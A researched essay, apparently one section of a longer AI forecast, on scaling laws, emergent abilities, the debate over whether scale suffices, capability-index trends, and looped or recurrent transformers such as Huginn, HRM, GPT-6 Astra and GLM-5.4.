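Larger models need more text, and the amounts soon become hard to supply. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 292 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion. Developers can repeat text to some extent. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated Wikipedia more than three times when training their own model, Chinchilla.

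The corrected formula puts the model with 10 trillion parameters within about 0.025 nats of the floor, which is less than the uncertainty about where the floor is. Beyond this size, forecasters could no longer use the law to determine whether larger models could still improve at prediction, even if there were enough text to train them.

In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, judged that developers could probably overcome the limits on compute, power and data through 2030. That is a reason not to predict an early halt to scaling, but the report covers only the first few years of a ten- to thirty-year forecast.

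Models can also generate some of their own training data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program could learn good play from the results of its games. A computer can likewise check many mathematical answers and programs, but it can't easily check an interpretation of a novel or a judgement about what somebody meant, so the supply of human text still matters for those tasks.

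### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in 2022 that the loss of large models was predictable but their specific abilities were not. The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues called these unpredicted abilities emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a standard example, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

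Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
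| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but its score on an all-or-nothing test stays near zero at first and then rises steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, some of the supposedly emergent abilities improved smoothly.

The same arithmetic makes the addition example much less dramatic. If we treat each sum as three digits, each right or wrong independently, the three scores correspond to getting about 22, 43 and 93 percent of the digits right. Doubling the model's size from 6 to 13 billion parameters added 21 percentage points. A further thirteenfold increase, or nearly four doublings, added 50. The jump looks sudden partly because nobody had tested a model of intermediate size.

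This explanation has limits. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so users may care more about the all-or-nothing score. Finding afterwards that improvement was smooth is also different from predicting it. In 2020, someone who knew the two smaller models' scores could have guessed that accuracy on individual digits would keep improving, but had no formula for how fast. The scaling law gives the average loss over all text, very little of which is arithmetic.

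Partial credit doesn't smooth out every jump. Krakauer and colleagues note that later studies questioned how general the result was. They also mention that the jumps may occur because larger models learn better from examples in a prompt and benefit more from being trained to follow instructions. So a sudden rise in a score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Some abilities may still change abruptly, as the earlier example of grokking suggests.

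### Predicting a particular score

Bad scoring only partly explains why forecasts of specific test scores have remained so unreliable. In later work, Schaeffer and colleagues found another part of the explanation in multiple-choice tests, where the mark depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the next most likely option 0.15, and so choose correctly. A larger model might give the right answer 0.30 but a popular misconception 0.35. Its loss on the right answer is lower, yet it gets the question wrong. Predicting the mark therefore requires predicting how the probability of every tempting mistake changes with model size.

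*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to extend scaling laws from loss to performance on tasks. As models grew, some abilities appeared abruptly, some got worse, and some got worse before they improved. Earlier research by Lourie found that as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. Well-chosen metrics help only partly.

Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when they differ in size or architecture. Lourie and colleagues rely on this regularity instead of forecasting each task separately. Researchers can use it to compare two designs with few resources, but not to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has yet reached. It also requires the training data to stay the same, and the data will change over twenty years.

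Their own experiments cover the first step, from size to loss. They fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters, then checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. Whether they found a law depended mostly on tuning, which means searching for good values of settings such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights). They found no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted larger models accurately.

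Small models need this much care because fewer of their possible settings work well. About 8 percent of random combinations of settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. So if a new design seems to scale badly in small experiments, the researcher may have tuned it badly. This weakens some pessimistic conclusions from small experiments, but extrapolating to much larger models is still risky. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors in the fit compound as one moves to larger models.

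### A stricter meaning of emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think the whole debate about jumps misuses the word "emergent". In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it allows a new, shorter description that makes the details unnecessary, whether or not the property appears suddenly. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule.

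A language model would show emergence in this sense if training had reorganised it around such compact descriptions and it used them to solve problems. A steep benchmark curve would not be enough to show this, and a smooth one would not count against it. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less. A calculator is highly capable, but it can't notice that two of its routines are similar and adapt one to a new purpose. A physicist, by contrast, can take the inverse square law, under which a force weakens with the square of the distance, from gravity and apply it to electricity and sound.

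Emergent intelligence, as they define it, is close to the first part of deep comprehension, which is forming concepts that apply to unfamiliar cases. They consider it unproven in language models, which they think show emergent capability at best. One of their reasons is that developers have trained these models to do well on benchmarks, so there is little reason to expect intelligence. This reason is weak because a training goal doesn't determine what a system develops to reach it. Their point about economy is stronger, because researchers who have traced how a model produces even a simple answer have usually found a huge number of entangled causes.

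There are small-scale counterexamples, such as Llama-3.1-8B's use of the same 28 units for sums, months and hours. A mechanism shared across tasks is the kind of evidence Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Nobody has shown that larger models rely on such mechanisms for most of what they do. The scaling law can't be used to test this, because many separate mechanisms and one compact rule can give the same loss.

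### The argument that scale is enough

After the release of GPT-3 in 2020, Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gave the classic argument for expecting larger models to gain understanding. Human writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and what people know about each other. A model trained to predict text first learns letter frequencies, then words, then which words go together. After that, correcting its remaining errors requires knowledge of the world. For example, it may predict that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or treat a character who died ten sentences ago as alive. To avoid such errors, it has to learn what freezers do and that death is permanent.

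Gwern also explains why a large model should learn general rules instead of relying on shortcuts. He writes that "neural nets are lazy", and a small network can reduce its loss quickly by memorising examples. But it can't memorise every sum on the internet. With enough data, a network that has learned to add will predict better and need less space than one that stores answers, so hard enough problems force networks to learn the general rules.

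Under his strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a design that scales, such as the transformer, training ever larger networks will produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour. He contrasts this with the view he attributes to DeepMind at the time, that researchers would still have to invent and adjust the necessary parts one by one.

Gwern set the goal at about 0.7 bits per character, which he gave as the error of people predicting English text. He asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted every text as well as a person. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, had an error of 1.94 nats per token. That is about 0.7 bits per character, assuming four characters to a token, a common rule of thumb for English. The comparison is rough, because the texts differ and human prediction is hard to test. Still, Chinchilla seems to have been around Gwern's threshold, and it plainly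 did not understand everything.

The LessWrong post *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* makes a similar point, that GPT-3 and even its two predecessors already beat people at guessing the next word. People are poor at this task, and a model can gain a lot from knowing exactly how often each phrase occurs. It can therefore match a person's average score even if it knows much less about everyday things such as freezers, because it knows much more about phrases.

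A weaker form of Gwern's argument still holds. A perfect predictor would have to get the hard cases right, so enough progress must eventually reach them. But human-level loss doesn't show that this has happened. Gwern wrote that the argument had never quite convinced him before GPT-3, because it might require more text than exists, or a model might learn only surface details. He also wrote that he didn't know what larger models would learn and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did.

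### Why the argument may prove too little

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* disputes the inference from what models would eventually do to what they will do in practice. A program that stores all its training text in a table and predicts whichever word most often came next would also approach the floor with unlimited text, so by the same argument it would be intelligent. Nobody expects that, because the table would need an impossible amount of text. The post concludes that the rate of improvement is what matters, and that a case for scale has to show that models can get there with realistic amounts of data and compute.

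This is correct, and the scaling law supplies part of the missing rate. A transformer improves far faster than a table would, because it can handle sentences it has never seen. But each halving still takes 50 to 90 times the compute, and the law describes how fast loss falls, not how fast comprehension improves.

The post also warns against trusting a method because its first steps succeeded. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of yes-or-no questions, can correctly label 45 percent of the pictures in a standard image test, but no amount of work on them will produce 99 percent. Other critics add that trends often stop without warning. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the 2000s when manufacturers decided that further increases weren't worthwhile. These examples show that a trend can end, but they don't help predict when a particular trend will.

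The post also objects that a model can perform well by memorising, much as a child can pass an arithmetic test by learning special rules, such as that anything times zero is zero, without understanding multiplication. GPT-3 could play chess but couldn't solve a small maze described in words. The post took this as a sign that GPT-3 had memorised many chess games and had no general ability to search. A reader replied that most people can play chess but couldn't fold a protein from a description of the rules, and nobody concludes from this that people only memorise. The maze is no longer good evidence, because GPT-6 Astra has since completed maze games whose rules nobody explained to it. The distinction between memorising and understanding is still useful, and the definition of deep comprehension includes unfamiliar cases to test for it.

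The post's point about memory has held up better. A language model stops learning when its training ends. If developers keep training it on new material, it tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A larger model that stays fixed after training would still have to store new discoveries in notes.

### What the record shows

Gwern and his critics would both accept that models have improved enormously since 2020, but how much of that came from size is an open question. The most convenient record of the improvement is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains. It estimates a single ability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, a site that charts the data, explains that only the difference between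 two models' scores is meaningful, and that old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162 by June 2026. Epoch AI estimated that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though the oldest scores are very uncertain.

The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which use a chain of thought. According to Epoch AI, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024. The best models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Some pairs of models in Epoch's data come close to isolating one cause:

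| Models compared | Main difference | Index scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion parameters | about 9 times the parameters | 115.4 and 125.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 and 405 billion parameters | about 6 times the parameters | 125.5 and 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | reinforcement learning for reasoning, same base model | 133.1 and 139.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking | longer reasoning before the answer, same size | 139.0 and 144.8 |

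Size clearly helps, and its effect shrinks roughly as the scaling law predicts. With the amount of text held constant, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss reduction of 0.09 nats for the first increase in Llama's size and 0.04 for the second, while the index rose by 10 points and then 3.5. This is only a rough check, because Llama was trained on different text from Chinchilla and Epoch's error ranges for the two larger models overlap. But it suggests that an average over many benchmarks follows the loss better than a single test does.

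The reasoning models gained 6 to 7 points without extra parameters, and their error ranges do not overlap their partners'. The best models without reasoning took about a year to gain as much. The gain also answers part of Kearns's worry that a combined ability score mostly measures size, since the models in each pair are equally large. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, which scored 137.6. A month earlier its much cheaper o3-mini had scored 141.5 using reasoning.

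Even the 6 points a year did not come from size alone, because developers also improved their data and training methods. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 130.8 in March 2025, slightly more than Llama 3.1 scored with 405 billion eight months earlier. After 2024 the leading companies put much of their effort into reasoning, so nobody knows how fast ordinary models would have improved if the companies had kept working only on those.

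The gains from reasoning can't be neatly separated by cause either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that companies increased reinforcement learning, compute at the time of use and written-out reasoning within the same few months. All of these also depend on a capable base model. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a method that a model sometimes finds, but it can do little if the model never succeeds.

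That analysis fitted several curves to early data and compared how well they predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. On three of four measures, the best fit was one line for models without reasoning and a higher, steeper line for models with it. Those three were the capabilities index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of task that models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

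Scores on the fourth measure, WeirdML, rose steadily but did not accelerate. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems and five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions, but says it has too little early data to be sure. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in areas where checking is hard, but it is probably not confined to code. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

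On this record, both sides of the argument about scale were partly wrong. Some critics suspected in 2024 that scaling might already be over, and anyone who took that to mean that capabilities would level off was badly wrong. At about that time, Marcus objected that the industry had replaced one scaling law with three, for initial training, later training and thinking time, and that all three were only observed regularities that would eventually run out. He was right that they are only observed regularities, but the newer two have so far supported about two years of rapid gains.

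People who expected size alone to be enough were also wrong if they meant larger models trained only to predict text, but many of them meant something broader. Gwern imagined large text models as one part of a system that also learned by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, and a 2025 note in his essay says that this is roughly what happened. The record to 2026 supports him well if "scale" covers any use of more compute in a known method. If it means only parameters and text, the gains have been real but slower. A forecaster who gives a probability that "scaling will be enough" should say which meaning she intends, because reinforcement learning for reasoning counts as scaling under the broad meaning and as an additional idea under the narrow one.

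The index alone can't extend the forecast much further. At 14 points a year, it would rise by 280 points in twenty years, nearly eight times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. No existing benchmark is hard enough to make such a score meaningful, and the trend is only two years old.

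## What recurrence adds

A recurrent model can compute for longer before each word, whereas a reasoning model has to write more text to compute for longer. In current models, the amount of computation before each word depends on the number of layers. People who expect recurrence to bring deep comprehension think this is too little to complete a line of thought.

### A fixed number of steps

Each layer of a transformer needs the output of the one below it, so the layers run one after another. Scott Alexander estimates on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the largest current models have around 100 layers. Each layer does a lot of arithmetic in parallel, but the model gets only about 100 rounds of it before it has to produce a word, however hard that word is to predict. Wider layers would let the model do more in each round but wouldn't add rounds.

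The theorists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what this limit means in papers from 2023 to 2025. A version of the shell game illustrates their results. The model gets a long list of swaps among five cups in a row and has to give their final order.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can. These circuits are networks of simple units that work in parallel and finish after a fixed number of rounds. Most experts believe that such circuits can't track the cups through lists of unlimited length, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every such model fails beyond some length, however well its developers train it.

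With chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and read it back. Each word then takes only a little computation, and the number of steps grows with the list of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that this is enough for a shell game of any length. They also showed that if the number of written steps may grow as some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as some fixed power of that length.

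A deeper model could manage without writing anything down. In one round, it would merge the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and so on down the list. In the next round, it would merge those rearrangements in pairs. Each round halves the list, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can do this if it repeats a block of layers a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The same amount of repetition lets it work out whether two places in a maze are connected.

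Today's models may fail at long problems because of their training rather than their depth. These proofs concern what a network could compute with the right weights, and training may never find those weights. Ten rounds fit comfortably into 100 layers, even if each round takes several layers, so a model that loses track after 30 swaps has probably not reached the limit. Its training may just not have found the halving method.

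The halving method also doesn't work for every problem. There seems to be no general way to find out what an arbitrary computer program will have done after a million steps except to run it. A model with twice the depth gets about twice as far on such a problem, which is still far short of a million steps. To finish, it has to write down intermediate results or loop for as long as the problem requires.

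### Inside a looped transformer

One of the looped models that Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained has 28 layers in three groups. For each word, it works as follows:

1. Eight opening layers run once. They turn the word and its context into an internal state, a long list of numbers.
2. Twelve middle layers transform that state, and the result goes back to the first of the twelve. The model makes eight passes through this block with the same weights each time.
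3. Eight closing layers run once and turn the final state into probabilities for the next word.

A recurrent model with 8 opening layers, 12 middle layers that run 8 times, and 8 closing layers performs 8 + 12 × 8 + 8 = 112 layer runs. It needs about as much computation per word as an ordinary transformer with 112 layers, but only a quarter of the memory for its weights. Many designs also feed the output of the opening layers back in before each pass through the middle layers, so the original question stays available however much the state has changed.

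Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, carried a state from each word to the next, so they had to process a text in order. The transformer, introduced in 2017, dropped this recurrence so that it could be trained on all the words of a passage at once. A looped transformer keeps that advantage because its loop runs through the layers rather than along the text.

The idea is nearly as old as the transformer. In 2018, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues proposed the Universal Transformer, which applied one layer repeatedly and could vary the number of repetitions from word to word. For several years afterward, most of the work was theoretical or small in scale (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*). In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters,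 from scratch. Ouro followed the same year and could compete with mainstream open models.

Huginn repeats only its middle layers, whereas Ouro repeats its entire stack. When Huang and colleagues trained both designs at the same size and on the same text, Huginn's did better on all ten benchmarks. They suggest the middle layers can specialise in refining the state if separate layers handle reading the input and choosing the next word.

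### What a repeated layer is worth

Running a layer again takes as much computation as running a new one. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) used 116 training runs to test whether it is as useful. Every model ran 20 layers per word. An ordinary model had 20 different layers, while a model with four passes had only eight. It ran two opening layers once, a block of four layers four times, and two closing layers once (2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20).

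They then fitted the Chinchilla law with one change:

L = E + A/(N₁ + r^φ × N₂)^α + B/D^β

N₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once per word, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of passes. The exponent φ measures how much repetition helps. If φ were 1, a repeated layer would be as good as a new one, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

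In a model with 410 million parameters and four passes, about 200 million parameters run once and 210 million are in the repeated block. Four passes make the block count for 4^0.46, or about 1.9, times its size, so the model performs like an ordinary one with roughly 600 million parameters (Schwethelm and colleagues give 580 million). But training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary model with 200 + 4 × 210 million parameters, or about a billion. The loop therefore adds the equivalent of 170 million parameters, while the same extra compute could have trained a model with nearly 600 million more.

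With the same training compute, the looped models always had a higher loss than ordinary ones. The gap was 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. In a check with about 20 times the compute of the main experiment's largest runs, the gap for four passes was still 0.06 nats. A developer with enough memory would therefore get a lower loss by building distinct layers than by looping the same ones.

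The value of φ also depends on how developers train the loop. Many save compute by adjusting the weights using only the last few passes. Schwethelm and colleagues found that this lowered the loss for a given amount of training compute but reduced φ to 0.38, so each pass contributed less. Passing several parallel streams of information between the loops, instead of one, raised φ to 0.65. The exponent of 0.46 therefore applies to one design, and better designs already exist.

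A team at Meta reached a more favourable result. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, kept the number of parameters the same and added passes, so every pass increased the compute. In their law, the gain approaches a ceiling:

effective parameters = N + κ₁ × N₂ × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/κ₂))

Here N is the number of parameters in the whole model, κ₁ sets the height of the ceiling and κ₂ sets how many passes it takes to get near it. They fitted this formula to models with up to eight passes and used it to predict the loss with 16. Its typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a formula of Schwethelm's kind, in which the gain keeps growing. Sixteen passes is still a small number, so the ceiling is an extrapolation, though a plausible one, since no pass adds new weights.

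Recurrence can add more when the model is a mixture of experts, where each word uses only part of the network, because the second pass can send a word to different experts than the first pass did. In a training run on the scale of a trillion tokens, a looped mixture with 1.3 billion parameters matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion on reasoning benchmarks. Both used the same training compute, but the looped model needed more compute to produce each word.

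These findings conflict less than they seem to. Schwethelm and colleagues replaced distinct layers with repeated ones and measured the loss. The Meta team kept the model's size fixed and added passes, and its twofold gain is on reasoning tests. A looped model can have a higher average loss over all text and still do well on the small part that requires several steps of inference.

Huang and colleagues' results show the difference task by task. The table compares their looped model with two ordinary transformers, one with the same number of parameters and one that does the same amount of computation per word. This looped model doesn't feed the opening layers' output back in. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the gap between the ordinary models that the loop closed.

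| Test | 28 layers, 0.73 billion parameters | Looped, 0.73 billion | 112 layers, 2.9 billion | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 81% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 49% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |

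Looping helped on school mathematics nearly as much as quadrupling the parameters did. It helped little on trivia, because more computation can't supply a fact the model hasn't stored. The paper also compares looped and ordinary mixtures of experts trained with matched compute. The looped model beat the ordinary one on GSM8K and DROP and equalled it on MATH500, with a quarter of the stored parameters.

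This is good evidence that repeated layers can do real reasoning, but weaker evidence about deep comprehension. Solving a school mathematics problem requires combining facts in a new way, but the problems all resemble one another, and none of the ten benchmarks was designed to test whether a model notices that a question makes no sense.

### Looping for longer

In practice, looped models usually get worse when they run for more passes than they had in training, so a model that benefits from eight passes may not benefit further from 80. The proofs about growing depth, however, rely on a model that can keep running for as many passes as it needs to finish.

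Yang and colleagues tested the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro on GSM8K. Its score rose over the first few passes, peaked, and was 20 percent below the peak after eight passes. To find out why, they trained a much simpler model, a single layer run four times, to add pairs of four-digit numbers. They then ran the layer more than four times and tracked its internal state.

Ideally, the state would stop changing once the model had found the answer. Instead, it failed in one of two ways, depending on where in the layer the designers put normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers to a standard range. In some versions, the state grew with every pass until the closing step could no longer interpret it. In others, it stayed within bounds but settled on something useless. Opening and closing layers made little difference.

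To fix this, they varied the number of passes during training and penalised the model if small changes in its state grew from one pass to the next. The model then stayed reliable on addition when it ran for longer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the peak score rose by 4 percent, and the fall after eight passes shrank from 20 percent to 8 percent. So the problem comes partly from the training method, and researchers may well solve it. So far, they have shown that a loop can keep working indefinitely on addition, but they have not shown this for word problems.

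### Models that deepen during training

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found a benefit that increases with scale. That would be a leap in the sense of a change in how fast performance improves with compute. They started each model with few passes through its middle block and added more partway through training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so depth may be wasted early on.

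They tried this in two ways. In a looped version, every pass used the same weights. In the other, each new pass got its own copy of the block, which could then learn something different. This second version is an ordinary deep transformer that started training with fewer layers, and it has no recurrence.

At 10^20 FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the version with separate weights to reach the same loss, and 1.36 times as much as the growing loop. Both ratios increased with scale. A standard transformer that only rescaled its state between blocks and added back the output of its opening layers also improved, by a factor of 1.25. Sharing weights without growing the model did not improve the scaling exponent. Growth produced most of the benefit, and the loop mainly avoided the need to store more parameters.

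Chen and colleagues confirmed their law with a 7.4-billion-parameter model, trained with eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit the law. A standard transformer needed 1.8 times as much compute to match it. They also report that the model matched a version of GPT-3 while using about one-twentieth of the compute, but GPT-3 dates from 2020, and most of that difference must come from six years of other improvements.

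They project that the saving will reach 2.7-fold at 10^25 FLOP, more than 8,000 times the compute of their largest run. The projection appears to be for the version with separate weights, since its values continue that version's curve. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a 2.7-fold saving, if the projection holds, would equal ln 2.7 / ln 5 = 0.62 years of growth, or about seven months. If compute growth slowed to a doubling each year, the same saving would equal about 17 months of growth.

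The exponent improves only slightly. Between the tested model and the projection, compute increases more than 8,000-fold, while the saving increases by a factor of 1.5, from 1.8 to 2.7. An improvement this small is not a reason to move a forecast from 2060 to 2035.

Recurrence may help more when training text is scarce. The same researchers also trained models for ten passes over a fixed collection of 100 million tokens. Ordinary models began to memorise the collection as they were made larger. Looped models memorised less of it, because looping adds depth without adding parameters, and they matched the best ordinary model's loss with 2.2 times less compute. However, the collection was tiny by current standards.

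It isn't settled whether sharing weights alone can improve the exponent. According to Chen and colleagues, another group reported in 2026 that looped mixtures of experts saved more compute as they grew, even with a fixed number of passes. That group's data and design are proprietary, so the result is hard to check.

### Tiny models that revise their answers

The most surprising results for recurrence have come from very small networks. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues released in 2025, has 27 million parameters. Its design is inspired by the brain and has two recurrent parts, a slowly updating one for planning and a quickly updating one for working out details. It takes a puzzle, such as a Sudoku or an ARC grid, and revises its solution several times without producing text.

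HRM scored 32 percent on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a strong result for its size. To find out why, ARC Prize replaced the model's two-part design with a plain transformer of similar size, and the score fell by only about five percentage points. Repeatedly revising the answer mattered much more, since one round of revision added about 13 points over none. Revision helped most when the model had also been trained with it.

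ARC Prize also found that HRM carried little over from one puzzle to another. HRM's training set included the worked examples that accompany each test puzzle. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31 percent on the public tasks, compared with 41 percent with the full training set. HRM therefore shows less deep comprehension than its score suggests, because it learns each puzzle almost separately through long training, whereas people see the rule after looking at three examples.

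Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design later in 2025. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) drops the brain-inspired hierarchy and uses one network of 7 million parameters, which alternately updates a scratch state and its current answer. TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, higher than HRM, with about a quarter of HRM's parameters. Huang and colleagues likewise found that separate fast and slow states made language models more complicated without a reliable gain.

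HRM-Text, a version of HRM for language, has 1 billion parameters and cost about $1,500 to train. On reasoning benchmarks it was competitive with open models that have two to seven times as many parameters. Chen and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much the loop contributed, because the developers trained HRM-Text on pairs of instructions and responses rather than ordinary text. As with HRM, a recurrent model's high score may come from its training, and only a comparison with a non-recurrent model trained in the same way can show what recurrence added.

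### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, many commentators described it as a looped transformer. Astra has the best ARC-AGI-3 scores, and if the commentators are right, it is also the largest test of recurrence so far.

The firmest public evidence is a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This limits how many layers a word passes through in sequence, whether or not some of them repeat, but the exact limit is not public because OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has.

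The rest is reported or inferred. Alexander treats it as established that Astra gets its extra depth from a loop. He offers his layer counts, 120 for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, as illustrations, and his suggestion that Astra loops two to four times is a guess about what OpenAI would have found economical. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka was more careful, calling the claims about Astra's design "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026).

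Even if the rumours are correct, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the loop contributed. Astra scored 96.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning setting at "none", in the harness with memory. Silent computation between the layers might explain the score, but OpenAI would have to publish results for the same model without a loop to show this, since Astra differs from its predecessor in many other ways. Pachocki's statement is a reason to doubt that the loop played a dramatic role. GPT-3 had twice as many layers as GPT-2, and people attributed its improvement to size and data, not to a new way of thinking.

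### GLM-5.4

The Chinese company Z.ai has been more open about its design. On 23 November 2026 it announced GLM-5.4, its first flagship model with a loop. The model has about 750 billion parameters and runs 28 of its middle layers twice.

According to Inc. Russia, Z.ai adapted its existing base model, GLM-5, to the loop with further training rather than training a model from scratch. This avoids most of the extra compute that Schwethelm and colleagues measured, because the model learns from most of its text using only the compute of a single pass. Z.ai says that in a trial with a 30-billion-parameter model, the loop added only about 10 percent to the training compute and raised the score on AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition, from 19.2 to 30.4 percent. That is a gain of between three and four correct answers out of 30. The compute and score figures come from OhmyNews' *카파시의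 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"*, a Korean article that also promotes another company's product.

Z.ai says that tasks that depend on memory benefit from more parameters, while tasks that depend on reasoning benefit from more computation. This matches the independent research. In Z.ai's internal tests, the clearest gains were in mathematics, science and work with long texts.

Z.ai's headline claim, that the model is comparable in intelligence to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, is harder to accept. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) points out that the announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model itself.

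The scaling laws imply that a loop alone couldn't do this much. Suppose Z.ai had repeated the whole model and not just 28 layers. With an exponent of 0.46, two passes would make 750 billion parameters count as about 1.03 trillion. If every repeated layer were as good as a new one, the total would be 1.5 trillion, and the twofold gain that Meta's researchers found on reasoning gives the same figure. Both totals are below 2 trillion. GLM-5.4 may still match some models of that size, since large models differ in how well their developers trained them.

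According to Inc. Russia, Z.ai admits that the model sometimes reasons for too long, going over the same problem again and revising its conclusions. The company is studying a version that would use more passes on hard tasks than on easy ones, as the Universal Transformer did in 2018. It also plans a much larger model with more parameters and more depth. Z.ai has promised to release GLM-5.4's weights after it finishes its safety work, and outsiders could then measure what the second pass contributes.

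### Thinking without writing

Besides adding depth, recurrence is hoped to let a model reuse its intermediate results without putting them into words. Alexander calls language slower and shallower than thought. At the top layer, a model's state consists of thousands of numbers, which it has to reduce to a single token. When processing later words, the model can access that state through attention, but only from higher layers. If it works something out in layer 90, it can't use the result in layer 1 of the next word unless it has written it down. A loop returns the state itself to an earlier layer, so no information is lost by reducing it to a token.

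This was disputed in 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, described future systems that think by feeding their internal states back into themselves instead of writing out their thoughts. Some critics said the scenario misled readers by relying on a hypothetical technology.

The critics were too dismissive of recurrence in general. Within two years, a major developer had put a loop into its flagship model, and it probably was not the first. But the scenario assumed that internal thinking would largely replace written reasoning, whereas GLM-5.4 still writes out its reasoning, with text 10 to 14 percent shorter on some benchmarks.

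Alexander gives two reasons why developers stop at a few passes. First, every pass adds computation to each word, so with a fixed amount of computation the model can write fewer words of reasoning. Second, models learn to reason in writing partly by imitating the enormous number of arguments people have written. Nobody has recorded thoughts as a neural network's internal states, so a model has to learn to think silently for a long time by trial and error.

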